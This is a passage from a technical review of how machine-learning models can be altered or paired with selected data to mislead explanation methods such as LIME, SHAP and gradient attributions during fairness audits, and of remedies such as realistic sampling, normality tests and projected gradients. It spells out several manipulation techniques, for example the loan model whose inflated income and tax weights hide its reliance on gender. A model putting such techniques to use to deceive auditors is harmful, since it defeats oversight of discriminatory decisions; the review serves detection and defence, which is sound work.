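If the model can't tell the auditor's inputs from real ones, it can't treat them differently. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) therefore replaces the artificial inputs with output from data generators, which learn how features go together. For example, ordinary SHAP might combine a large house with the price of a small one, whereas a good generator gives large houses high prices. The paper also gives the adversary the same generators, which makes the test more demanding.

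Two of the three generators made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but the third made it less robust. None helped much on Communities and Crime, where many features are shares of a population that must add up to 100%. The team suspects that the altered model learned this constraint but the generators did not. SHAP improved too, though less than LIME.

IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, was the most robust and resisted manipulation quite well even without a generator. This suggests comparing IME with SHAP, which the team did not test. Both estimate the same kind of quantity, so with the same reference data they should agree closely on an untampered model, and a large gap between them would be more suspicious than one between LIME and SHAP.

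The auditor needs data resembling the training set to fit a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to require owners of sensitive models to provide such data. Using generators changed LIME's explanations of honest models considerably but barely changed SHAP's and IME's. An auditor who switches to the generator-based version of LIME therefore can't reuse an old estimate of how much LIME normally disagrees with other methods.

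### Testing for a change in behaviour

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for the switch between rules directly. Their test checks whether the model's decision on an input fits its decisions on similar real records. It finds the 15 nearest records, measures the distance to those with the same decision and to those with a different one, and computes:

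Normality = d(different) / (d(same) + d(different))

If the records with the same decision are at distance 1 and the others at distance 3, normality is 3/4. If the model had made the opposite decision, normality would be 1/4. A model that switches to another rule on artificial inputs will give many of them decisions that don't match those of nearby records. The test result is roughly the average normality of real inputs minus that of artificial ones.

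| Dataset | LIME inputs, unaltered model | LIME inputs, altered models | SHAP inputs, unaltered model | SHAP inputs, altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any warning threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 catches every altered model without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12. That range is too narrow to rely on, because the two scores that bound it each varied by about 0.01 between runs. LIME's inputs are less realistic, so even an unaltered model's decisions on them look odd. An auditor with an unaltered model for the same dataset could set a threshold specific to that dataset, which would leave a wide range on COMPAS but still only 0.03 on Communities and Crime.

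The unaltered models in this test were simple rules, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary networks is unknown. Carmichael and Scheirer add that realistic records can be hard to collect and that thousands of queries may be expensive or make the owner suspicious. They did not test an owner who switches rules only occasionally.

They also used the normality score to repair the explanations, by discarding artificial inputs with abnormal decisions and generating new ones. On COMPAS, race returned to the top features for both LIME and SHAP. In one LIME test on Communities and Crime, the repair made the race feature more prominent in second place but not in first. The detection test still flagged that model.

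### Using only real records

Two further remedies avoid querying the model on artificial inputs. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a score called AXE in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, having introduced it in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). AXE predicts the model's decision on each person from its decisions on people with similar values for the features that the explanation ranks highest. The score is the share of correct predictions, and the model's behavior on artificial inputs cannot affect it.

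The team rebuilt ten of Slack and colleagues' altered models and scored a true and a false explanation of each. AXE preferred the true explanation all ten times. Of two scores that perturb features and measure the change in output, one failed to do so three times and the other seven. For the German Credit model built to fool LIME, the perturbation score for important features was 0.032 for the true explanation (gender) and 0.148 for the false one (loan payments), while AXE gave 1.000 and 0.680. A perturbation score could therefore mislead an auditor who uses it to settle a dispute about LIME, because both rely on artificial inputs, on which these models behave differently.

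The test was easy for AXE because the team wrote the explanations by hand, each with a single important feature, and the models used only one feature on real people. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts decisions, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a lender decides by postcode alone, and everyone in one postcode belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the other belongs to a second. Postcode and ethnicity would both score 1, so AXE could not show which one the lender uses. Irrelevant features scored between 0.53 and 0.79 in the experiment, so a score means little without others to compare it with.

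In *Don't Lie to Me*, Alvarez and Menzies (2022) present STEALTH, a system that queries the model on a few real records (256 for COMPAS and 64 for German Credit), trains a substitute model on the outputs and explains the substitute. They compared LIME's top features for the original model with those for the substitute by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

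This experiment measured disagreement with and without tampering. Across ten comparisons, the overlap for honest models ranged from 0.25 to 0.79, with a median of about 0.6. For models altered as in Slack and colleagues' work, it was 0.20 or less in nine comparisons and 1 in the tenth, which used medical survey data. A threshold between 0.20 and 0.25 would have caught nine of the ten altered models without flagging an honest one, but choosing it after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. The substitute may use different features from the original, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement on honest models. Alvarez and Menzies caution that other kinds of deceptive model remain untested.

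### An unaltered model with selected comparison data

All of these remedies look for an altered model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, left the model as it was and selected the records with which SHAP compares people. In their scenario, an auditor has found that a model favours one group, and the company says that legitimate features explain the gap. The auditor averages SHAP scores over comparisons between the two groups, so that:

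Sum of average scores = average output for group 0 − average output for group 1

A large score for the sensitive feature would contradict the company. The auditor can query the model and has its outputs for everyone, but for privacy reasons the company supplies only a sample of complete records from each group. The company samples the disadvantaged group fairly but chooses which records to include from the other group.

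An invented example shows how this can work. A lender approves anyone with a guarantor, and also men with a steady job. A woman with a steady job and no guarantor is refused. SHAP can compare her with either of two approved men:

| Comparison | Score for sex | Score for job | Score for guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a steady job and no guarantor | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man with a guarantor and no steady job | −1/3 | +1/6 | −5/6 |

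Both rows sum to −1, the difference between refusal and approval. Selecting men like the second shifts most of the attribution from sex to the missing guarantor. Because the lender approved both men, checking only the outputs would not reveal a problem.

In 46 experiments on four datasets, with samples of 200 records, the selection cut the sensitive feature's score by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, and by about 50% on Communities and Crime and a census dataset. The auditor's statistical tests compared the outputs for the supplied records with the outputs for everyone, and consistently missed the selection. The tests raised false alarms in at most 5% of fair samples. Laberge and colleagues mainly studied one sensitive feature at a time, and tested only the common version of SHAP that replaces features without regard to how they are related.

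A second attribution method would not necessarily help, because any method that uses the supplied records as its baseline is affected by how they were selected. An independent comparison sample would reveal the selection. In this scenario the auditor already has everyone's outputs, so they could pick 200 entries at random and ask for those records. This would disclose no more people's data than the company's own selection. An easier check is to change only the sensitive feature in the disadvantaged group's records and query the model again. In the invented example, changing the woman's sex turns the refusal into an approval, whichever men the lender supplies for comparison.

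## Models that mislead six explanation methods at once

Most of the manipulations described so far misled one method or one family of methods, and a method from another family often contradicted the false answer. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained small neural networks so that six methods all ranked a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, near the bottom. The six methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LIME and a version of SHAP.

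### Ranks before and after the change

The team used four tabular datasets about people. One was Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the others were German Credit, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset. The networks had up to nine hidden layers. The team hid one sensitive feature at a time, in ten combinations of dataset and feature. After retraining, each network hardly responded to tiny changes in the hidden feature.

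The table gives the results for gender in Adult, averaged over ten runs of a network with five hidden layers. Ranks run from 0 for the most important feature to 13 for the least.

| Method | Mean rank of gender, before → after | People with gender in their top five, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6.6 → 12.6 | 1,984.7 → 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 → 11.5 | 4,485.0 → 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 → 11.4 | 4,510.5 → 5.3 |
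| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 → 12.6 | 2,904.2 → 0.0 |
| SHAP (expected gradients) | 4.5 → 12.0 | 3,821.1 → 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 → 10.6 | 4,029.1 → 28.6 |

These figures describe people in the training data, but the ranks shifted in the same way for people the network had never seen. Gender was not originally a dominant feature, since no method ranked it first for more than about 106 people in an average run. The experiment therefore moved a feature of middling importance to the bottom of the rankings. This is a weaker result than that of Slack and colleagues, who hid the only feature a model used.

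Comparing the methods would probably not have revealed the change. Their mean ranks for gender ranged from 3.9 to 6.6 before it and from 10.6 to 12.6 afterwards, so on average they disagreed slightly less about the altered network than about the original. But averages can hide disagreement about individual people.

Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but many individual predictions changed. The next table gives the results on held-out people, averaged over networks of different depths.

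| Dataset | Hidden features | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age, gender, race | 2.7 to 3.1 | 10% to 11% |
| Bank marketing | Age, marital status | 2.2 to 2.3 | 7% to 8% |
| COMPAS | Age, race, sex | 2.7 to 3.2 | 18% to 19% |
| German Credit | Age, gender | 4.2 to 5.8 | 16% to 18% |

A regulator with a trusted copy of the original COMPAS network would notice that the altered network changed nearly a fifth of the predictions. Without that copy, the altered network would look like an ordinary one with slightly lower accuracy.

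### Why the change reached LIME

Dimanov and colleagues conclude that the change transfers to both gradient and perturbation methods, but their only evidence for perturbation methods comes from LIME. Their version of SHAP is expected gradients, which depends on gradients because it averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. They did not test occlusion or KernelSHAP.

LIME doesn't use gradients, but the coefficients of its linear model depend on the slopes near the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove an exact version of this connection. They compare SmoothGrad with a simplified LIME that fits an unweighted linear model to the outputs for noisy copies of the input. If both methods use Gaussian noise with variance σ², then with enough copies they give feature i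 the same score:

Scoreᵢ = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Here a is a noisy copy of the input, and the covariance measures how strongly the output rises and falls with feature i.

For example, suppose gender is coded as 0 for women and 1 for men, and a network's score is 0.2 for any value up to 0.3, rises linearly to 0.8 at 0.7, and stays there. Changing a woman's value to 1 raises her score by 0.6, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the plain gradient gives gender no importance. SmoothGrad and the simplified LIME both give it 0.002 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.21 when it is 1. The result depends on how far the noisy copies lie from the input, and using LIME instead of a gradient method makes no difference.

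If an auditor ran these two methods with the same noise, any disagreement between them would therefore be sampling error, and the second method would add no independent evidence. The proof does not cover standard LIME exactly, because by default the software first groups each feature's values into ranges. Some of its artificial inputs may then cross from one gender to the other, which might be why LIME kept gender in the top five for more people than the other methods did.

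### A misled method or an accurate answer to the wrong question

Two kinds of network could produce these ranks. A network with a hidden dependence still treats men and women differently but responds only to a large change in gender, as in the example above, so its low gradient is misleading. A network that relies on proxies has stopped responding to gender and discriminates through features correlated with it, such as whether someone is listed as a husband or a wife. Its low score for gender is accurate but is not evidence that its decisions are fair to women.

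Dimanov and colleagues illustrate the use of other features with an invented model that ignores gender and uses only one other feature. It classifies five people and makes one mistake, denying the good outcome to a woman who deserved it.

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving people who get the good outcome (equal opportunity) | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct decisions (equal accuracy) | 0 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
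| People who get the good outcome (demographic parity) | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |

Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values would all correctly give gender a score of zero. One woman's case doesn't establish a pattern, but a model could make the same mistake about any number of women if the feature it uses poorly reflects what they deserve.

Dimanov and colleagues, however, favour the view that their retrained networks had a hidden dependence on the sensitive feature. They compared these networks with others that could not use the feature because it was held constant for everyone during training. The retrained networks were more accurate, so they seemed to be using information from the feature. This is good evidence if the training was otherwise equivalent. But the retrained networks were already fully trained before the retraining began, and the extra training might account for some of the difference.

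The team also plotted partial dependence, which is the average output when the feature is set to the same value for everyone. They conclude from the plots that retraining can considerably change how a network responds to the feature. This is compatible with either explanation, because a response that had become flat would also be a considerable change.

Integrated gradients provides some evidence against a hidden dependence. In the example with a jump between 0 and 1, it would attribute the full 0.6 to a man's gender if the baseline were 0. In the experiment, it ranked gender in the top five features for thousands of people before the change and for about five people afterwards. Integrated gradients changes all the features along its path, so it does not measure exactly the effect of changing gender alone. Still, a large effect would probably have shown up for many people.

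Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, repeated the retraining on Adult and found clearer evidence of proxies for sex. Their network's output no longer depended on sex, but more than 98% of its predictions on the test set stayed the same. The gap between the sexes in the rate of high-income predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, while the marital status and relationship features gained importance. Begley and colleagues call the zero score for sex "a correct explanation".

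Their result also shows that a network's high accuracy is weak evidence of a hidden dependence on sex. If fewer than 2% of predictions changed, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a network can stop using sex and stay almost as accurate. When Dimanov and colleagues hid gender in the same dataset, their networks lost 2.7 points of accuracy on average.

Whichever explanation is right, the low ranks did not indicate how fair a network was. Dimanov and colleagues found no consistent pattern across six standard fairness measures. Some networks became less fair after retraining, some became fairer, and others hardly changed. Even the illustrative examples differ between two versions of their paper. The workshop version reports that retraining more often increased unfairness in equal opportunity and demographic parity, and the conference version reports that it reduced unfairness on both measures.

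A high score for a sensitive feature can be misleading too. When Begley and colleagues corrected a network so that men and women received high-income predictions at similar rates, the corrected network used the sex and relationship features to offset the effect of marital status. Whether a network depends on sex therefore does not determine whether its outcomes are equal for men and women.

Developers sometimes use the same kind of training with good intentions, to steer a network towards explanations they consider correct so that it stops relying on irrelevant features. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, point out that this closely resembles deliberate manipulation, and ask whether it corrects the model's reasoning or accidentally falsifies the explanation.

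### Evidence that would still reveal the unfairness

An invented example shows which checks would work on each kind of network. One network scores women 0.2 and men 0.8, and its output doesn't change when the input for sex moves slightly from either value. The other ignores sex and scores unmarried people 0.2 and married people 0.8. In this population, 80% of the men and 30% of the women are married.

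| Check | Hidden dependence on sex | Marital status as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient for sex | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of switching a woman's sex and nothing else | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gap between men and women with the same marital status | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gap between the average scores of men and women | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Only the gap between group averages reveals both networks. Switching a person's sex in the input directly tests for a hidden dependence on sex but can't detect a proxy. Comparing matched pairs of real men and women can reveal a proxy, here marital status, if the auditor doesn't match on it. That choice depends on whether the auditor considers marital status a legitimate reason for different scores.

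*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* argues that explanations must include more information to be suitable for audits. For a sensitive feature, the most useful addition would be the range of values over which the explanation holds.

Begley and colleagues calculate Shapley values that add up to the gap between two groups' average predictions, rather than explaining one prediction. In their experiment, retraining the model moved the score from sex to the marital status and relationship features, but an owner cannot reduce the total without reducing the gap. The auditor still needs representative data. Laberge and colleagues showed that an owner who selects the comparison records can change how scores like these are divided among the features.

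The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that explanation methods applied after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The proxy example supports this for attributions to the sensitive feature alone. But a method with this limitation may still prove that a model is unfair, as switching sex does for the network with a hidden dependence.

Outcome rates can be misleading as well. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) altered models' outputs in a way that moved fairness measures towards their ideal values and reduced SHAP's attributions for protected features to effectively zero. An auditor who checked both the fairness measures and SHAP would have found that they agreed. If people receive the altered outputs as decisions, the gap between the groups really has shrunk. But a model's owner could show the auditor altered outputs and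 use others in practice, so the auditor needs records of real decisions.

Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, prove that exact Shapley values cannot detect a related manipulation of outputs. Two common ways of estimating those values do detect it, with varying success. More accurate estimates would therefore not necessarily improve an audit, and disagreement between two versions of SHAP might be a useful warning.

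### Later work on several families

Few studies examine misleading several families of explanation methods together. Noppel and Wressnegger list 31 entries on misleading explanations, 5 of which cover methods that need access to the model's internals as well as methods that need only its outputs. The list omits work by Dimanov and colleagues, which would be a sixth. Even a study that covers both kinds of method may mislead each with a separate manipulation.

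*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) tests whether one alteration to an image can affect several explanation methods for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. On three image collections, the alteration shifted CLIP's own similarity maps, a gradient-based map, and maps from ScoreCAM and RISE, a perturbation method that hides random parts of the image. The shifted maps could still conflict with each other, in which case comparing them might expose the altered image. But the paper also argues that methods designed for older image networks are unreliable on CLIP even on unaltered images, so a conflict between them would be hard to interpret.

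Work on defences is narrower. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a new explanation method on models like those of Slack and colleagues, but each model targets either SHAP or LIME. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, protected image classifiers by training them on deliberately altered images. This worked well for Grad-CAM, the only explanation method they tested, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 22 points.

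Hahnemann and colleagues add that an attacker has to anticipate which of at least 150 explanation methods the defender will use, and that the defender could choose at random. Dimanov and colleagues' results suggest that choosing from so many methods helps less than one might expect, because an attacker who flattens a network's response to gender doesn't need to guess the defender's method if most of the candidates measure that response.

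None of these studies tests activation patching or probes, nor does any of the 25 entries in Baniecki and Biecek's table of attacks on explanations. The closest method in the table is TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a human concept, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. Like a probe, it uses a linear classifier to find the concept in the model's activations. If a network discriminated through proxies such as marital status and relationship, a probe might well detect gender in its activations, because those proxies reveal much about gender. But detecting gender there would not show whether the predictions depended on it.

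## A loan model on which the methods agree and mislead

Dimanov and colleagues' results did not show whether six methods had failed to detect a network's dependence on gender or had correctly found that it was gone. A much smaller model avoids that uncertainty because anyone can check its arithmetic. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues devised it for *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* to show how a bank could disguise a discriminatory loan model without changing any of its decisions.

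The bank scores applicants by gender, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and by income on a scale from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

A woman with an income of 1 scores −0.8, which the model converts into a 31% probability of approval. A man with the same income scores 1.0, which converts to 73%.

The bank then adds taxes as a third feature. Everyone in the example pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this expression to the score gives:

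Score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

The explanations change even though every applicant's score stays the same. For the woman with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, gradient × input gives (−0.9, 400.1, −400) for gender, income and taxes. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values, all with a zero baseline, give exactly the same numbers. In occlusion, for example, setting her income to zero lowers the score from −0.8 to −400.9, a difference of 400.1.

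Under the original weights, gender had 90% of the total absolute attribution. It now has 0.1% and ranks last. An auditor who compared a gradient method with a perturbation method would find perfect overlap and perfect rank correlation, and so would get no warning.

### Why the four methods had to agree

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that this agreement follows from three properties that many attribution methods share:

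- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two functions, its scores are the sums of their scores.

A linear model is a sum of functions that each use one feature. For each function, sensitivity requires every other feature to receive zero, so completeness means the feature it uses receives the whole difference in output, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Linearity means the attributions for the full model are the sums of those for the individual functions. Any method with these properties must return gradient × input on a linear model with a zero baseline. Occlusion is not complete in general, but it gives the same result here because the features do not interact.

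The four matching explanations are therefore no stronger evidence than one. Their agreement confirms only that the software works and that the model is linear, and a fifth method with the same properties would add nothing. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that, under a further continuity condition, such methods stay close to gradient × input on nearly linear models.

### What breaks the agreement

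Occlusion asks how the model would score a woman with an income of 1 who pays no tax, and no such applicant exists. The points that integrated gradients uses all obey the tax rule, but at each one it measures how the score would respond if income rose while taxes stayed the same, which cannot happen either. An auditor can instead use only changes that respect the rule:

| Check | Original weights | New weights |
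|---|---|---|
| The four methods, with a zero baseline | (−0.9, 0.1, 0) | (−0.9, 400.1, −400) |
| The four methods, with a man of the same income as the baseline | (−1.8, 0, 0) | (−1.8, 0, 0) |
| Removing income and taxes together | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient projected onto realistic directions | (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) | (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) |

Every check except the first gives the same result for both versions of the model and shows that gender matters far more than money. In the second row, gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the distance from the new baseline. The methods still agree, but their results now describe a comparison between two possible applicants.

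The last row projects the new weights onto the directions in which applicants can differ, which are gender, (1, 0, 0), and income and taxes together, (0, 1, 0.4). The dot product of the new weights with the second direction is 400.1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 0.1. Dividing by that direction's squared length, 1.16, and multiplying by the direction gives (0, 0.09, 0.03). The huge weights on income and taxes nearly cancel, and the weight for gender stays at 0.9.

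The zero-baseline explanation still describes the formula accurately. If the tax rate fell to 39%, the woman's score would rise by 10, and someone testing the model for data-entry errors would want to know that. But it is a poor answer to a regulator who wants to know why the bank refuses these applicants. An auditor might also notice that two very large scores nearly cancel, though rank correlation and top-feature overlap don't capture this. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, and real taxes do not follow income so exactly.

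Removing related features together requires knowing which ones are related. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives this approach some support by proving that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed.

An odd division of credit between income and taxes would not prove tampering, because honest training can also produce one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once match each trained model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse the order of two such features.

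### The general theorem

The loan example works because real applicants never test the model in one of its three directions. With images, many more directions go untested. A 28 × 28 picture has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and pictures of clothing vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways.

Anders and colleagues assume that realistic inputs form a smooth surface S of dimension d inside a space of dimension D, with d much smaller than D. Take any model g whose slopes have a finite limit, and any target explanation t. The theorem says that another model g̃ exists for which:

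g̃(x) = g(x) for every x on S

(1/D) Σᵢ (∂g̃(x)/∂xᵢ − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D for every x on S

The scores are on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The second model gives the same output as the first on every realistic input, but its gradient matches whatever explanation its owner wants to within a mean squared error of d/D.

The proof uses coordinates at a realistic input, with d of them running along the surface and the other D − d leading away from it. Matching g on S determines the slopes only along the surface. For each remaining direction, the proof adds a term equal to the desired slope times the distance from the surface in that direction. This term is zero on S, so it sets the slope without changing any realistic output. Smooth weights that add up to 1 then join these local constructions into a single function. The D − d free components match the target exactly, and each of the other d has a squared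 error of at most 1, so the average squared error is at most d/D.

An all-zero explanation is within 0.25 of any target, so the theorem's guarantee means little unless the ratio d/D is well below 0.25. In the loan example the ratio is 2/3, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful, even though the disguise works. On Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues treat realistic images as varying in about 30 directions around each picture, which gives a ratio of 30/784, or about 0.04.

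The theorem also covers gradient × input and one version of LRP, but not perturbation methods. It proves that a suitable function exists but not that a network can learn it. In experiments, networks did learn to produce maps shaped like the number 42 for every image. The maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. The team reports that a single network misled the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so the three would have agreed.

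Occlusion might have exposed these networks, but the team did not test it. In the loan model, the false slope continues to the baseline, so occlusion repeats the gradient's error. In a network, the false slope has to exist only near real images, so the network could behave quite differently on masked ones. But realistic data do not determine its output on masked images either, and Slack and colleagues used that freedom to mislead LIME and SHAP.

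### How well the projection works

The remedy replaces the gradient ∇g(x) with P∇g(x), where P keeps only the component along the surface of realistic inputs. Two models that agree everywhere on this surface have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

With real data, the auditor has to estimate the surface. For the digits and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat approximation to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few similar pictures for that, so they trained a separate network to learn how its images vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike and were less noisy than ordinary gradient maps. When the team trained networks to distort the projected maps directly, these were considerably harder to distort than the ordinary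 ones, even with more than twice as much weight on the false target during training.

The guarantee is weaker for integrated gradients because the method's path may leave the surface and because Anders and colleagues reuse the original input's projection at every point on the path. They also expect estimating the surface to be difficult and to require a lot of computation for datasets as varied as ImageNet.

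The way projected gradient × input divides credit between related features also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the loan example, it gives 0.086 to income and 0.014 to taxes. If the bank recorded taxes in a unit 100 times smaller, so that the woman's taxes were 40 instead of 0.4, almost the whole 0.1 would go to taxes. The score for gender would stay the same, so the projection would still expose the discrimination.

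### Other ways to stay realistic

Shapley values can also be computed from realistic inputs alone. The method in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, so someone with a known income gets a matching tax bill. Any two models that agree on realistic inputs therefore have identical Shapley values. If the average income is 0.5 and men and women earn the same, the woman's values are (−0.9, 0.025, 0.025) for both versions of the loan model.

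The team tried this on a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They retrained it to stop responding to sex, and 98.5% of its predictions stayed the same. The ordinary Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the realistic version gave similar explanations before and after. Frye and colleagues think the zero hides a bias that both networks share. Begley, a co-author, also led the study that called a zero score for sex correct in a very similar experiment. The conclusions differ because the ordinary value measures whether the formula uses sex, while the realistic value measures whether information about sex is relevant to the output.

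Ordinary Shapley values can also fail when nobody has tampered with the model. Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features and planted outliers in which the first five features contradicted the rest. A detector found every outlier, but ordinary Shapley values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more. The realistic version made far fewer mistakes, but it also credits features the model ignores. In the original loan model, for example, taxes have no weight but get the same score as income. On complex data, the auditor also needs a second model to fill in the missing values.

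Another approach is to train the model on inputs like the baseline. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on text with many words masked, so that masking a word to measure its importance produces the kind of input the model was trained on. They say a faithful attribution must predict the effect of an intervention, and the model's training must have prepared it for that intervention. Occlusion on the loan model predicts the effect perfectly, but the model's training did not prepare it for the intervention. The approach helps developers who want faithful explanations, but it is less useful against a dishonest owner, who could train the model to behave differently whenever the input contains a mask.

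### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

Realistic inputs do not remove every difficulty. Take two models, each with a single input x and a baseline of zero. Model A is f(x) = 0.5x. Model B is f(x) = x up to 0.75 and f(x) = 1.5 − x after that. At x = 1 both output 0.5, so integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give 0.5 for both. But a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient distinguishes them, since it is 0.5 for A and −1 for B.

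Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Their definition of linearity requires only that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends on its own function. The user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near an input, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. For any rule the user might apply:

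True-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1

Each rate is for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature varies continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The possible models include ones that show either behaviour nearby and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

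The proof implies that, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has that behaviour and receives that score from every complete and linear method. Integrated gradients and SHAP can therefore agree exactly without indicating whether the output would rise or fall.

This is a worst case, and an auditor who knows more about the model, such as that it is linear, can avoid it. The loan model misleads for a different reason. Its weights describe changes that no applicant can make. Caraker and colleagues say the theorem proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but this is wrong because integrated gradients has both.

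Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. If SHAP and the plain gradient disagreed on tabular data, an auditor would therefore have some reason to trust the gradient, at least about small changes.

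The proposed alternative is to query the model repeatedly around the input. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a 1% change in output with more than 90% reliability and no false positives. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the auditor has to know which few to test.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

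Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, treat disagreement as something a developer can reduce. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets both to predict accurately and to make the plain gradient and integrated gradients agree. They measured agreement as the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order. On housing data, this share rose from 87% to 96% for the two methods used in training, and from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points across the three datasets but stayed above that of a linear model.

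Schwarzschild and colleagues favor agreement for practical reasons, and do not argue that it makes a model easier to interpret. When methods agree, the choice between them matters less, so people who rely on the explanations face fewer arbitrary decisions. Agreement can also serve as a sanity check.

They tested whether the methods had come to agree on uninformative answers by adding as many random features as there were real ones and counting how often a random feature appeared in a method's top five. Across 18 combinations of dataset and method, the rate fell in 12, stayed the same in 1 and rose in 5. The largest rise was for SHAP on the housing data, from 8.7% to 20.4%, but chance would give 98.5%, so the explanations still contained information. However, the loan model would pass this test too. Each of the four methods would give a random feature with no weight a score of zero, while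 still ranking gender below income and taxes.

The training also made the networks more nearly linear. This does not fully explain the increase in agreement, because another technique made networks similarly linear but barely increased agreement.

Bove and colleagues object that developers normally use explanations to learn about a model, so it is odd to change the model to suit the explanations. They slightly misdescribe the method, which trained on the plain gradient and integrated gradients, not LIME and SHAP, but this does not affect their objection.

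If this kind of training kept disagreement low in honest models, an auditor could set a lower warning threshold and catch smaller manipulations. But a dishonest developer could use the same training to suppress the warning. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test their networks against tampering, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be larger.

### What agreement supports

When two methods share a baseline, their agreement supports conclusions only about comparisons with that baseline. If occlusion and Shapley values match for many applicants, the features probably interact little between the baseline and those applicants. An auditor can then rerun both methods with a different baseline. In the loan model, replacing the zero baseline with a man of the same income moves all the attribution to gender.

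Agreement can be even less informative when the methods share a neighbourhood. When SmoothGrad and the simplified LIME that Agarwal and colleagues studied use the same noise, a match between them does not show that the neighbourhood suits the auditor's question. Han and colleagues proved that no method is best in every neighbourhood, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with wider and narrower noise.

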